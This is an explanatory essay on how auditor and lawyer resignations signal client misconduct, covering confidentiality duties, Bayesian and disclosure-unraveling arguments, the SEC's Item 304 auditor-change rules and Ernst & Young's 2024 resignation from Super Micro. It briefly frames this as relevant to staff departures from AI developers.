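# Auditor and lawyer resignations as signals of client misconduct, and what they suggest for departures from AI developers

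## Why a resignation alone tells outsiders little

Auditors and lawyers sometimes resign because they have found or suspect misconduct by a client. They also resign over fees, staffing, conflicts of interest and clients that look too risky to keep. Investors, lenders and regulators often see only that the professional has left, and the person who could best explain why usually owes the client a duty of confidentiality that continues after the job ends. Lawmakers and professional bodies in several countries have responded with rules that require some disclosure about a departure. Outsiders face a similar problem with AI developers, since only some of the staff who work on the risks of these companies' systems give a public reason when they leave.

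### What each professional does, and for whom

An auditor examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present its position. Management prepares the statements and is responsible for them, while the auditor is responsible for the opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies, and its *AS 1000* (2024) sets out their general duties. The auditor must be independent of the company and must obtain "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, that the statements are free of material misstatement from error or fraud.

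The company pays for the audit, but outsiders are meant to benefit from it. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor has an obligation to protect investors that goes beyond its relationship with management or the audit committee, the part of the board that deals with the auditor. The extent of this obligation is disputed. While the standard was still a proposal, the Center for Audit Quality's *What You Need to Know About the PCAOB’s AS 1000 Proposed Rule* accepted on the profession's behalf that auditors serve the public interest, but denied that they owe investors a legal duty.

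A company's lawyer has a different job from its auditor. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most American states have adapted into their own, list the lawyer's functions as adviser, advocate, negotiator and evaluator. Only the evaluator, who examines a client's legal affairs and reports on them, does anything close to an audit, and even that report may go only to the client.

A company's lawyer represents the company itself, acting through its authorized constituents, under the common wording that the Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* follows. Officers, managers and employees are not clients unless the lawyer separately agrees to act for them, as the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Representing Organizations and Reporting Client Problems* explains. In practice, senior managers tend to hire and instruct the lawyer, so this distinction is easy to overlook, and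 it matters most when those managers are the wrongdoers. *Duties to Organizational Clients* (Simon, 2016) calls treating managers as the client the "Managerialist Fallacy".

### What confidentiality leaves them free to tell

The *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026) of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) bars accountants in public practice from disclosing confidential client information without the client's specific consent. It makes exceptions for subpoenas, for professional reviews and disciplinary bodies, and for disclosures required by law or regulation, such as Item 304, the American rule on what a public company must disclose when its auditor changes. None of these exceptions gives accountants a general right to warn the public.

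The code does provide a limited way to warn a successor when an accountant withdraws after finding, for example, irregularities in a client's tax return. If the successor gets in touch, the departing accountant should suggest that the successor ask the client to let the two accountants talk freely. The successor is then "on notice of some conflict", and can draw a conclusion if the client refuses. But the successor has to make contact first, and nobody else is warned. The AICPA adds that confidentiality is not meant to help an unscrupulous client hide illegal acts by changing accountants, and advises the departing accountant to consult a lawyer.

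Lawyers have a stricter duty of confidentiality, which the ABA justifies on the grounds that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so to obey the law, when they know the conversation will stay private. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers' Duty of Confidentiality, Part V* explains that the ban on disclosure continues after the lawyer has stopped acting for the client. It can apply even when the client's misconduct forces the lawyer to leave. Under one version of the rule published by the North Dakota Courts, a lawyer whose services would materially further a client's crime or fraud must withdraw and, subject to exceptions, must not disclose the client's confidences afterward.

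Lawyers can always report up, which means taking the matter to higher levels of the organization, ordinarily as far as the board. The North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* also requires a lawyer who withdraws over such a matter to make sure that the organization's highest authority learns of the withdrawal. Rules differ on reporting out, to a regulator or the public. The D.C. Bar notes that the ABA's model rule allows some disclosure of an organization's confidences that would be improper with other clients, but that the District of Columbia's own rule does not.

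### Three ways to leave

A silent resignation gives outsiders no explanation or warning. If an auditor resigns this way, the only visible sign may be a new signature on the next year's audit opinion.

Some professionals who resign tell someone outside only that they have left or that they no longer stand behind their earlier work. A lawyer's "noisy withdrawal" is an example, since it warns others without revealing the client's confidences.

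An explained resignation comes with a published reason, such as a disagreement over the accounts or a failure of the company's internal controls.

If every professional who leaves must send a notice, one that gives no reason shows only that the person left. But a notice without a reason may be nearly as informative as one that gives a reason if professionals send them only when they suspect wrongdoing.

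### How much each exit reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on these differences. All the figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose that 2% of audit clients are engaged in misconduct, and that in a given period auditors resign from 30% of those clients and from 3% of the rest. Then

P(misconduct | resignation) = (0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.0060 / 0.0354 ≈ 17%.

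In this example, auditors are ten times as likely to leave a guilty client as an innocent one, but about five in six resignations still involve innocent clients because there are so many more of them. Auditors can also have reasons to leave innocent clients. Under the AICPA's code, an audit firm may have to give up an engagement because one of its people has breached the independence rules, which may have nothing to do with the client's conduct. The PCAOB requires an auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence to either disclaim an opinion or withdraw, and evidence may be missing because of fraud or just bad bookkeeping.

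Now suppose that some auditors publish a reason for resigning that points to a problem, and that this happens in 20% of misconduct cases and 0.2% of the others. Auditors resign without giving a reason in another 10% of misconduct cases and 2.8% of the others. The counts for 10,000 clients are as follows.

| What outsiders learn | Clients engaged in misconduct | Other clients | Probability of misconduct |
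|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| The auditor resigned | 60 | 294 | 17% |
| The auditor resigned and gave a reason | 40 | about 20 | 67% |
| The auditor resigned and gave no reason | 20 | about 274 | 7% |

If an auditor resigns and nobody notices, outsiders still put the chance of client misconduct at 2%. If every departing auditor must send a notice but none may explain, a notice raises that estimate to 17%. If auditors may explain, the estimate rises to 67% when they do and falls to 7% when they don't, because most auditors with something to report will have reported it.

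The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a paper on how people should read signals, uses the odds form of Bayes' rule. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The prior odds here are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A resignation multiplies them by 10, an explained resignation by 100, and an unexplained one by about 3.6.

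These results depend heavily on the assumed share of clients engaged in misconduct, which outsiders seldom know. If the share were only 0.5%, a resignation would raise the probability of misconduct to about 5%, and an explained resignation would raise it to about 33%. At 10%, the figures would be 53% and 92%. Most misconduct in this example also leads to no resignation, since the auditors of 140 of the 200 misconduct clients stay on.

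### When silence counts as bad news

According to a well-known argument, outsiders should be able to do much better than 7%. If an innocent explanation existed, somebody would give it, so silence must mean the worst. Economists call this unraveling. Harbaugh and To (2005) state the standard result, which is that people benefit from disclosing even mediocre or bad news, because otherwise others will suppose that the truth is worse.

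*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in a box and may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If he says a box holds "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven, he would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to always give the true number, even when it is low.

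Milgrom proves the same thing for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he does report must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. But buyers who understand his strategy are right on average, so the two estimates must have the same average over all the data he might hold. Since the first estimate is never lower than the second and their averages are equal, the two must always match, so he hides nothing that matters to the buyer.

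If the argument applied to auditors, each of the 294 innocent clients in the invented example would release its auditor from confidentiality and have it confirm that they parted over fees or staffing. Only clients among the 60 engaged in misconduct would stay silent, so the probability of misconduct after an unexplained resignation would be 100% instead of 7%.

Unraveling, in which outsiders treat silence as bad news, requires statements that are safe to make and easy to check, and departing professionals can rarely make such statements. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers, which nobody can. "We parted over fees" is closer to the doctor's claim. An accusation is also risky, since the auditor who makes it may face a lawsuit and frighten off other clients.

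Outsiders must also be able to tell when someone is withholding information. Milgrom grants that his model is extreme on this point, because the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An outsider cannot tell whether a departing auditor suspected anything, so a client with something to hide can appear to have nothing to report.

The largest obstacle is the duty of confidentiality. When professionals are not allowed to explain why they left, those who left over misconduct and those who left over fees both stay silent. Their silence is what Milgrom calls a neutral signal, equally likely whatever the truth, so it gives outsiders no reason to change their minds and they are back at 17%. The client could still consent to disclosure, and in principle its refusal should count against it. But consent is risky even for an honest company, which cannot be sure what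 a departing auditor will say, and the public seldom learns that anyone asked. A legal duty to disclose can partly make up for the lack of voluntary disclosure. If professionals must report a problem when they leave, and mostly comply, a departure without a report becomes mildly reassuring.

### Exit and voice

People dissatisfied with an organization can leave it or complain and try to change it, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He thought exit was generally easy unless loyalty held people back, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. But exit conveys little information. *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, by Levine, observes that one can count the people who leave without learning why they left or what would have kept them. James Mattis, for example, resigned as US defense secretary in late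 2018 but, according to Public Books' *Listen Closely*, did not publicly criticize the president until June 2020. Exit is more powerful when combined with voice. The City Ethics website describes the threat to resign under protest, and so reveal what a government wants hidden, as an official's greatest weapon. Officials who have promised secrecy cannot make that threat, and auditors and lawyers make much the same promise when they take on a client.

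### Five questions for any disclosure rule

Rules on departures try to provide some explanation of why a professional left without destroying the confidentiality that gave the professional access to the client's information. The rules balance these aims differently, and they can be compared by asking five questions.

1. What triggers the duty? It may apply to every departure, or only to one that follows a disagreement or a suspicion of illegality. A broad trigger produces many notices that mean little, and a narrow one gives people a reason to deny that it applied.
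2. Who speaks? The client has the most to hide and the professional has the most to fear, so some rules make one of them report and let the other confirm or contradict the account.
3. To whom? A board, a successor, a regulator and the investing public can each do different things with the information.
4. What must the speaker disclose? The bare fact of leaving and a specific reason were worth 17% and 67% in the example above.
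5. What protects the speaker? Without some shelter from lawsuits, professional discipline and lost business, people who must give a reason will tend to give the blandest one available.

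## The American rule on disclosing a change of auditor

When a public company in the United States changes its auditor, it must follow the same disclosure procedure regardless of who ended the relationship or why. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, a set of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosure requirements, lists what the company must reveal. The company gives its account first, and the former auditor then states publicly whether it agrees.

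### From the departure to the auditor's letter

When an auditor resigns, declines to stand for reappointment after the current audit, or is dismissed, the company has four business days to report the change under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for significant events that cannot wait for the next regular report. Under staff guidance from the SEC (2011), moving to another firm in the same international network also counts as a change if the new firm is a separate legal entity with its own PCAOB registration. If the company changed auditors because the PCAOB revoked the old auditor's registration, it must disclose the revocation.

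The company must give its former auditor a copy of the disclosure no later than the day of filing. It must also ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the disclosure and, if not, where it disagrees. The company files this letter publicly as Exhibit 16. If the letter isn't ready when the company files its 8-K, it is due within ten business days after that filing, and the company must file it within two business days of receiving it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure*, a parallel rule for small companies that the SEC has since abolished, set the same deadlines for the copy and the letter.

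Suppose an auditor resigns on Monday, March 2. The company's 8-K is due by Friday, March 6, and the auditor's letter by Friday, March 20. Investors may therefore have only the company's version for two weeks, although the auditor can send an interim letter with its main concerns. If the auditor sends nothing, the company should disclose the lack of cooperation, according to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, the law firm Cooley's guide to the rule. An auditor that has already reported illegal acts to the SEC under Section 10A, a separate law, must still write its Item 304 letter, according to the rule text on FindLaw.

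The company may have to repeat the disclosure in its annual report or in the proxy statement it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting. This gives the auditor another chance to reply. An auditor who thought the disclosure wrong or incomplete could add a statement of about 200 words to the document, under an instruction in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), again from the small-company version of the rule.

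### What the company must disclose

Item 304(a)(1) covers five matters:

1. How the relationship ended (resignation, refusal to stand again or dismissal) and when.
2. Whether the auditor's report on the financial statements for either of the past two years was anything other than a clean opinion, and if so, in what way.
3. Whether the board or its audit committee recommended or approved the change.
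4. Any disagreements with the auditor.
5. Any reportable events, which are certain warnings that the auditor gave the company.

The second item covers a "going concern" paragraph, in which the auditor expresses doubt that the company can stay in business. The company must disclose an adverse report on its internal controls as a reportable event rather than under this item.

The company must disclose disagreements and reportable events from its two most recent fiscal years and the "subsequent interim period". The SEC (2011) interprets that period as ending on the date the auditor left, not just at the end of the last quarter. If the company in the example above uses calendar years and the auditor resigned in 2026, the disclosure must go back to January 1, 2024. The company must disclose a warning it received during that period about its controls, even if it fixed the problem before the auditor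 left.

### What counts as a disagreement

The SEC adopted its present definition of a disagreement in 1988, which *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* (Rietberg, 1988) reproduces. A disagreement must concern accounting principles or practices, disclosure in the financial statements, or the scope or procedure of the audit. It must be serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in the audit report if it had not been settled to the auditor's satisfaction. It must also be between the people responsible for the financial statements at the company and those responsible for the report at the audit firm, so an argument between a junior auditor and a bookkeeper doesn't count.

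A disagreement counts even if the auditor won it. Suppose a software company sells three-year subscriptions and wants to record all the income in the first year. The audit partner insists on spreading it over three years and threatens to qualify the report, and the finance director gives way. If the auditor leaves six months later, the company must disclose the dispute even though the published accounts were right. The SEC reads "disagreement" broadly, so the two sides need not have quarreled, but an initial difference that disappears once the auditor has the full facts does not count.

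The company must describe each disagreement and state whether the board or audit committee discussed it with the auditor. It must also state whether it has authorized the former auditor to answer the new auditor's questions fully, and explain any limits. If a client refuses to let the former auditor discuss a disagreement with the new one, the refusal therefore becomes public, whereas under the AICPA's code only the new auditor would learn of it.

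### Reportable events

An auditor may have serious doubts about a company without disagreeing with its managers, for instance when they accept that the company's controls are poor. Since 1988, companies have therefore had to disclose four kinds of warning from an auditor, whether or not they disagreed with the auditor. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the auditor told the company | Example |
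|---|---|
| The company lacks the internal controls it needs to produce reliable financial statements. | One employee can add a supplier, approve its invoices and pay them, and nobody checks. |
| The auditor can no longer rely on what management tells it, or is unwilling to be associated with management's financial statements. | The finance director denied having any side agreements with customers, and the auditor then found three. |
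| The auditor needs to expand the audit significantly, or has information that might undermine past or future statements if it investigated further, but it left before doing the work. | The auditor hears of fictitious sales at a foreign subsidiary, and the company dismisses it before it can visit. |
| The auditor has concluded that its information materially undermines past or future statements, and it left before anyone resolved the issue. | The auditor finds that last year's accounts overstated inventory by a third, and resigns before the company corrects them. |

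The first kind of warning is the easiest to apply, because the SEC treats a formal finding of "material weakness" as equivalent to it. A material weakness is a flaw in controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught. A lesser flaw, known as a "significant deficiency", is not reportable in itself, but it may lead the auditor to expand the audit, which can be reportable. The second kind of warning was central to Ernst & Young's 2024 resignation from the server maker Super Micro, which the next section covers.

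These events all occur only if the auditor has told the company something. If an auditor resigns over a suspicion it never raised, the company has no reportable event to disclose.

The SEC requires a company that had no disagreements with its auditor to say so, but a company with no reportable events need not mention them. If a filing doesn't mention any, readers have to infer that the auditor gave no warning, which is reasonable only if companies generally comply.

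### Why the company need not give a reason

Item 304 does not require a company to explain why it changed auditors, so a company can comply fully without telling investors the reason. Rietberg writes that Form 8-K did require companies to give their reasons before 1988, but the SEC chairman's 1985 description of the form, which Rietberg also quotes, mentions no such requirement. The disclosures the SEC adopted in 1988 cover how the relationship ended and what had happened between the company and the auditor.

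Compliance Week reported that Grant Thornton was the only accounting firm to call publicly on the SEC to require disclosure of why a company and its auditor had parted. In the same article, the head of the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's lobby, pointed out that companies change auditors for many reasons unrelated to fraud. That could equally be an argument for disclosure, because it would help companies whose reasons were innocent.

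It is hard to get companies to say truthfully why they changed auditors. Rietberg cites interviews from the mid-1980s with companies that had recently done so. Lower cost was mentioned by 32%, better service by 29% and the need for a larger firm by 19%. In 19% of cases the change had followed a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, yet no company gave that as its reason. A separate study found that 14% of all auditor changes followed a disagreement.

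The facts that Item 304 does cover are harder to misstate, because the auditor knows whether it gave a warning or threatened to qualify a report. A dismissed auditor usually cannot know why management really dismissed it, so it could do little to check a stated reason. But an auditor that resigns knows why it did. The case for requiring a reason is therefore much stronger for resignations, but the rule treats resignations and dismissals alike.

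### Opinion shopping and the growth of the rule

The SEC developed these requirements mainly out of concern about opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor who will accept an accounting treatment that its current auditor rejects. Rietberg describes a manufacturer that wants to develop a new technology without showing the cost in its own accounts. It sets up a subsidiary, sells the shares to outside investors, lends the subsidiary the money and keeps a dominant position on its board. The current auditor insists on combining the two companies' accounts. A second firm is willing to keep them separate, so the manufacturer changes auditors.

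Accountants replied that their work involves judgment and that patients also seek second opinions from doctors. Rietberg accepts the point about judgment but rejects the comparison, because a company shopping for an opinion already knows which answer it wants, while a patient wants to find out what is wrong. A bad medical opinion also harms the patient who sought it, whereas a misleading audit mostly harms investors and creditors.

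In the early 1970s, a company had to report hiring a new auditor on Form 8-K, but not an auditor's resignation or dismissal. In 1974 the SEC extended the requirement to both and asked for a description of all disagreements between company and auditor, including settled ones. An internal memo by Seamons (1974), in *Disclosure of Auditor-Client Relationships*, explains that the proposals were designed partly to give accountants more leverage over management, as well as to inform investors. An auditor who can warn that a dispute will become public is harder to dismiss quietly. The memo also records that the SEC's corporate finance staff doubted whether the agency should interfere in the relationship between auditor and client at all.

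The SEC narrowed the disagreement requirement in 1976. Two years later it complained that reporting had seriously deteriorated, and pointed to filings in which the company reported no disagreements but the former auditor's letter contradicted that claim.

The number of public companies changing auditors then rose 75% between 1981 and 1984, to a record 523. Most changes were probably innocent, since accounting firms were competing fiercely on fees, but some were not. Broadview Financial Corporation went to four of the eight largest accounting firms, besides its own auditor, before it found a firm that would accept its treatment of real estate transactions. The SEC alleged that the company had overstated its revenue and income by about $4 million. In another case, two savings and loan companies dismissed their auditors and hired a firm that let them improperly defer losses. The SEC barred three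 of that firm's partners from work with public companies, two of them for three years.

In 1985 the SEC asked for comments on three possible rules:

- A company that changed auditors would disclose whether it had sought other accountants' opinions on specific issues, or had hired a firm whose view differed from the former auditor's.
- A company would disclose every request for an outside accounting opinion, even if it kept its auditor.
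- A company would name the accountants it had consulted before any change in its accounting principles.

The response was overwhelmingly negative, and most commenters thought the profession could regulate itself. The rules that took effect in May 1988 were closest to the first option. They defined disagreements and reportable events, and required a company to disclose certain consultations it had held with its new auditor in the previous two fiscal years. The SEC dropped a proposal that would also have covered consultations with other accountants whose views differed from the new auditor's. Under the final rule, a company in Broadview's position might have to disclose its talks with the firm that agreed, but not with the four that didn't.

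Rietberg thought the new rules only extended the old remedy. An auditor that fears losing a client may give in to it, and if the auditor keeps the client, there is no change of auditor to report. Rietberg wanted the SEC to set up inquiry centers for disputed accounting questions, which would have dealt with the pressure directly.

Later research supports the concern about opinion shopping. In a study summarized by the American Accounting Association, researchers treated a company as an opinion shopper if its choice to keep or replace its auditor fitted a pattern of avoiding a going-concern opinion. They found more misstatements among the shoppers. This method can detect companies that shop by keeping a lenient auditor, which a rule that applies only to changes of auditor does not cover.

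FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Form 8-K* explains that the present disclosure deadline of four business days took effect on August 23, 2004. It replaced deadlines of five business days for some events, including auditor changes, and 15 calendar days for others. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, had called for faster disclosure.

### The auditor's own notice to the SEC

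The 8-K procedure depends on the company filing the form. In March 1988, two participants in a meeting with the SEC's chief accountant, Edmund Coulson, suggested that a departing auditor should tell the SEC in writing that it had left. Coulson replied in a letter to the AICPA (SEC, 1988) that such a notice would be most useful when the company had failed to file its 8-K or the auditor's letter. He worried about receiving large numbers of uninformative notices. The AICPA (1988) asked its section for members who audited public companies to consider a rule, and the section later adopted one.

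The PCAOB took over this requirement and has now rewritten it as *AS 1310*. An auditor that resigns, declines reappointment or is dismissed must notify both the company and the SEC if the company does not report the change in an 8-K on time. The notice is due by the end of the fifth business day after the auditor determines that the relationship has ended, usually the day after the company's deadline. The auditor must report that the relationship has ended but need not say why. The standard will apply to all audit firms registered with the PCAOB (Federal Register, 2025).

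AS 1310 is not yet in force. The PCAOB adopted it in 2024 together with QC 1000, a standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. Both were due to take effect on December 15, 2025, but the PCAOB postponed them by a year. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments to QC 1000, subject to SEC approval, but kept its effective date of December 15, 2026. The older requirement applies until then. Mondaq's *PCAOB Delays Implementation of QC 1000 Until December 2026* reports that the rules awaiting replacement remain in effect.

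### Proposals that could affect the rule

The SEC's main disclosure proposals of 2026 address other subjects but could affect auditor disclosures indirectly. One would let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to NCACPA's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). This change should not shorten the look-back period for disagreements and reportable events, which runs to the day the auditor leaves.

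Another proposal would exempt more companies from the fullest reporting requirements. A company can now become a "large accelerated filer", the category with the heaviest duties, after 12 months of public reporting. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) describes a plan to raise that minimum to 60 months. Companies in the lightest category do not need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. If more companies fell into that category, auditors might find fewer material weaknesses, and companies would then have fewer reportable events to disclose.

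### Can the auditor correct the company's account?

The rule lets the company write the first account of its auditor's departure, even though the company may have something to hide. The defense of the rule is that the company knows, when it writes its 8-K, that the auditor can contradict it in public. The AICPA's exception for Item 304 leaves the auditor free to do so, and the conflicting filings that the SEC complained about in 1978 show that some auditors did.

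The auditor has to state whether it agrees with what the company wrote, which guards against false statements better than incomplete ones. The company need not give a reason for the auditor's departure, so an auditor who resigned over suspected fraud could truthfully agree with an 8-K that left the suspicion out. The disclosure of reportable events makes such an omission less likely, but only if the auditor raised its concerns with management before leaving.

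The SEC suggested in its 1985 request for comments that some accountants also want to avoid ill will, and so convince themselves that a dispute over the accounts wasn't the real reason they lost a client.

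## Ernst and Young's resignation from Super Micro, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 Ernst & Young (EY), one of the world's four largest accounting firms, resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian maker of AI servers. In its resignation letter, EY gave a reason that closely matches the wording of one of the reportable events in Item 304. EY did not accuse anyone of fraud, but the company lost a third of its market value the day investors read the letter. People still disagree about whether EY was right to leave.

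### The concerns of July 2024

Super Micro's audit committee investigated the company's sales and revenue recognition in 2017, and several employees then resigned, including the chief financial officer. In 2020 the company paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC investigation of its accounting, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Capital Brief. It replaced its auditor, Deloitte, with EY in March 2023 and reported the change in a routine 8-K (Supermicro, 2023).

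EY's first audit of Super Micro covered the year that ended on June 30, 2024, and EY never finished it. In late July, it raised concerns with the audit committee about governance, internal controls, transparency and the completeness of what the company was telling EY. It also warned that the annual report was at serious risk of being late, according to extracts from the company's filing in TipRanks' *Supermicro plunges after Ernst & Young resigns as registered public accountant*.

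The board appointed a new director, the lawyer Susie Giordano, and made her the sole member of a special committee to investigate. She hired the law firm Cooley and the forensic accountants Secretariat Advisors. They examined the rehiring of people who had left after the 2017 investigation, the company's recognition of revenue, its compliance with export controls, and its disclosure of dealings with related parties.

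On August 27, Hindenburg Research, which had bet that Super Micro's shares would fall, published a report alleging "fresh evidence of accounting manipulation". That month, Super Micro announced that its annual report would be late.

### The resignation and the 8-K

Information from the special committee's review made EY more doubtful. According to the Associated Press's *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*, EY questioned whether the company "demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values" and whether its board could oversee the company independently of its chief executive, Charles Liang, and other managers. Both questions follow the opening principles of the COSO framework, a widely used standard for judging a company's internal controls.

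The committee gave EY its interim findings on October 2. EY resigned on Thursday, October 24, and Super Micro filed its 8-K on Wednesday, October 30, the last day the rule allowed.

Investors could read EY's account immediately, because the company's 8-K quoted the resignation letter and attached EY's separate letter to the SEC, dated October 29. Longport reported that EY agreed with only parts of the filing. EY did not necessarily dispute the rest, since a former auditor cannot vouch for matters such as the company's search for a replacement.

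The shares fell about 33% that day. Some of the fall may have reflected practical problems rather than suspicion of fraud. Without an auditor, Super Micro risked losing its Nasdaq listing, which required audited accounts. Its lenders also wanted audited accounts. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* describes a loan amendment, reported on November 1, that gave the company more time to supply them but required it to keep at least $150 million in unrestricted cash.

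### A severe warning in standard words

The central sentence of EY's letter, as Capital Brief printed it, can be set beside the reportable events point by point.

| What EY told the company | Nearest reportable event |
|---|---|
| It could no longer rely on management's representations. | The auditor can no longer rely on what management tells it. |
| It could no longer rely on the audit committee's representations. | None. The rule refers only to management. |
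| It was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". | The auditor is unwilling to be associated with management's financial statements. |
| It could not continue "in accordance with applicable law or professional obligations". | None. |

EY gave both of the warnings that this reportable event covers, and it distrusted the audit committee's representations as well as management's. This matters because an auditor who distrusts management would normally take the problem to the audit committee.

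Losing trust in management can end an audit even if the auditor has found nothing wrong with the figures. An auditor can check an invoice against a delivery record, but it has to ask managers about things that may leave no record, such as an unwritten promise to take goods back. If it doesn't believe their answers, it may never have enough evidence to sign the audit report. EY's sentence was therefore about whether it could do the audit, and did not identify a false number or claim that anyone had lied.

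EY's letter showed that the problem was serious but did not identify it. The only explanation for EY's change of mind was "information that has recently come to our attention". Auditors can be more specific. Intelligize points to BorrowMoney.com, a small Florida company whose auditor left in the same year over concerns about management's integrity, which the auditor linked to an ongoing SEC investigation.

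The timing also shows why the rule covers the period after the last complete fiscal year. Moomoo's *Super Micro Computer* (2024), an automated summary of the 8-K, notes that EY had issued no audit reports before it left, so the company had no EY opinion to disclose. Another Moomoo summary of the filing records no disagreements or reportable events in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Both years had ended before EY raised its concerns in late July, so Super Micro could have left out the whole dispute if the rule had covered only those years.

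### Super Micro's answer

The company disagreed with EY's decision in the same 8-K. It said that the special committee had not finished its work and that it expected nothing EY had raised to lead it to restate its accounts. On November 5 the committee announced that it had found no evidence of fraud or misconduct by management or the board. On November 18 Super Micro hired BDO as its new auditor. Gerut (2024), in *Super Micro just hired a new auditor*, wrote that this step might save the company's Nasdaq listing.

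The committee's final findings followed on December 2. According to Supermicro's *Form 8-K* (2024), the committee found that the facts supported neither EY's resignation nor the conclusions in EY's letter. The lawyers spent over 9,000 hours on the review and the accountants over 2,500. They interviewed 68 people and collected more than nine million documents.

The investigators reviewed the company's revenue accounting by examining 52 sales made between April 2023 and June 2024, including two that EY had picked out. In choosing sales, the investigators gave preference to large ones, those involving rehired staff and those whose delivery dates had changed. The committee did not disagree with the company's accounting for any quarter in that period, and found no pattern of shipping incomplete products at the end of a quarter to record revenue earlier.

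The shares rose about 30% on the news. On February 25, 2025, Supermicro (2025) filed its overdue annual and quarterly reports without restating any earlier accounts, which meant it met Nasdaq's filing requirements again.

The Justice Department and the SEC subpoenaed Super Micro in late 2024, after the Hindenburg report. In *Note 13. Commitments and Contingencies*, part of a filing from the second half of 2025, the company wrote that it was cooperating and that nobody had yet been charged.

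### The indictment of March 2026

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people connected with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to Reuters' *Super Micro begins independent probe after criminal case against co-founder, others*, prosecutors allege that the three sent American-made servers through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where they were repackaged in unmarked boxes and smuggled into China. The alleged scheme moved at least $2.5 billion of technology, including more than $500 million between April and mid-May 2025.

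Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. The company put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended Sun's contract, and Liaw resigned from the board. The shares fell 33.3% the next day, to $20.53, about the same percentage they lost when EY's resignation became public. The 33.3% figure comes from an investors' complaint published by the law firm Bernstein Liebhard (2026), which alleges that Super Micro hid illegal sales to China and material weaknesses.

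Two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, led a new investigation with a different law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson, and the consultants AlixPartners. Supermicro (2026) announced on August 20 that the investigation was complete. Asianet Newsable's *SMCI Clears Senior Management In Export Control Investigation* reports that the directors found no evidence that current senior management had known of the alleged scheme, or that the company had sold controlled products directly to known restricted parties. They also found no evidence that possible diversion of servers had made the published accounts unreliable. The company dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct.

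The directors' finding applies only to "current" senior management, so it does not cover Liaw, who was a senior vice president when prosecutors charged him but had left by the time the directors reported.

The indictment concerns export controls and does not by itself confirm what EY said about governance, internal controls or the reliability of management. A company can account correctly for a sale that breaks export law. The half-billion dollars of shipments in the spring of 2025 also came after EY resigned.

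EY's resignation is loosely connected to the later export charges. The 2024 committee reviewed 11 export transactions that EY had flagged. It reported no sign that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls, and it considered the compliance program reasonable. National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues* (2026) notes that this review dealt largely with possible shipments to Russia, while the charges are about China. It adds that the company no longer denies that violations may have occurred, and instead blames individuals who evaded its controls. If prosecutors prove their case, the 2024 assurance about exports will look too generous, or at least too narrow. That would be a reason to put less weight on the committee's other assurances, but it wouldn't show what EY knew.

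### Sound warning or excessive caution?

The best evidence for EY's position comes from the committee that rejected its conclusions. EY had complained in July 2024 that Super Micro was not telling it everything. The committee, which reviewed the rehiring of nine people, found that in June the company had signed a consulting agreement with the former chief financial officer who resigned after the 2017 investigation, without telling EY beforehand. The company had also been slow to tell its audit committee or its auditor about some other people it was rehiring.

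The committee saw no bad faith in this. It attributed the lapses mainly to David Weigand, who was both chief financial officer and chief compliance officer, and recommended that the company split the two jobs and hire a new chief financial officer. The board agreed and began a search, but Weigand was still introduced as chief financial officer on Supermicro's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), more than 20 months later. Even if every lapse was innocent, an auditor that learns late about the return of a former chief financial officer has good reason to wonder whether the company has told it everything else it should know.

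EY raised its concerns about a month before Hindenburg published its report, so it was not simply reacting to bad publicity.

Other evidence suggests that EY may have left to limit its own risk, which would not require Super Micro to have done anything wrong. BDO took over with Liang and Weigand still in charge and finished the audit that EY had abandoned, and the company restated nothing. EY left only 12 days before the committee announced its preliminary conclusions, and could have waited for them. Super Micro had a record with the SEC and was under attack from a short seller, and EY had not yet signed an opinion on any of its accounts. By leaving then, EY avoided having to defend an opinion in court later.

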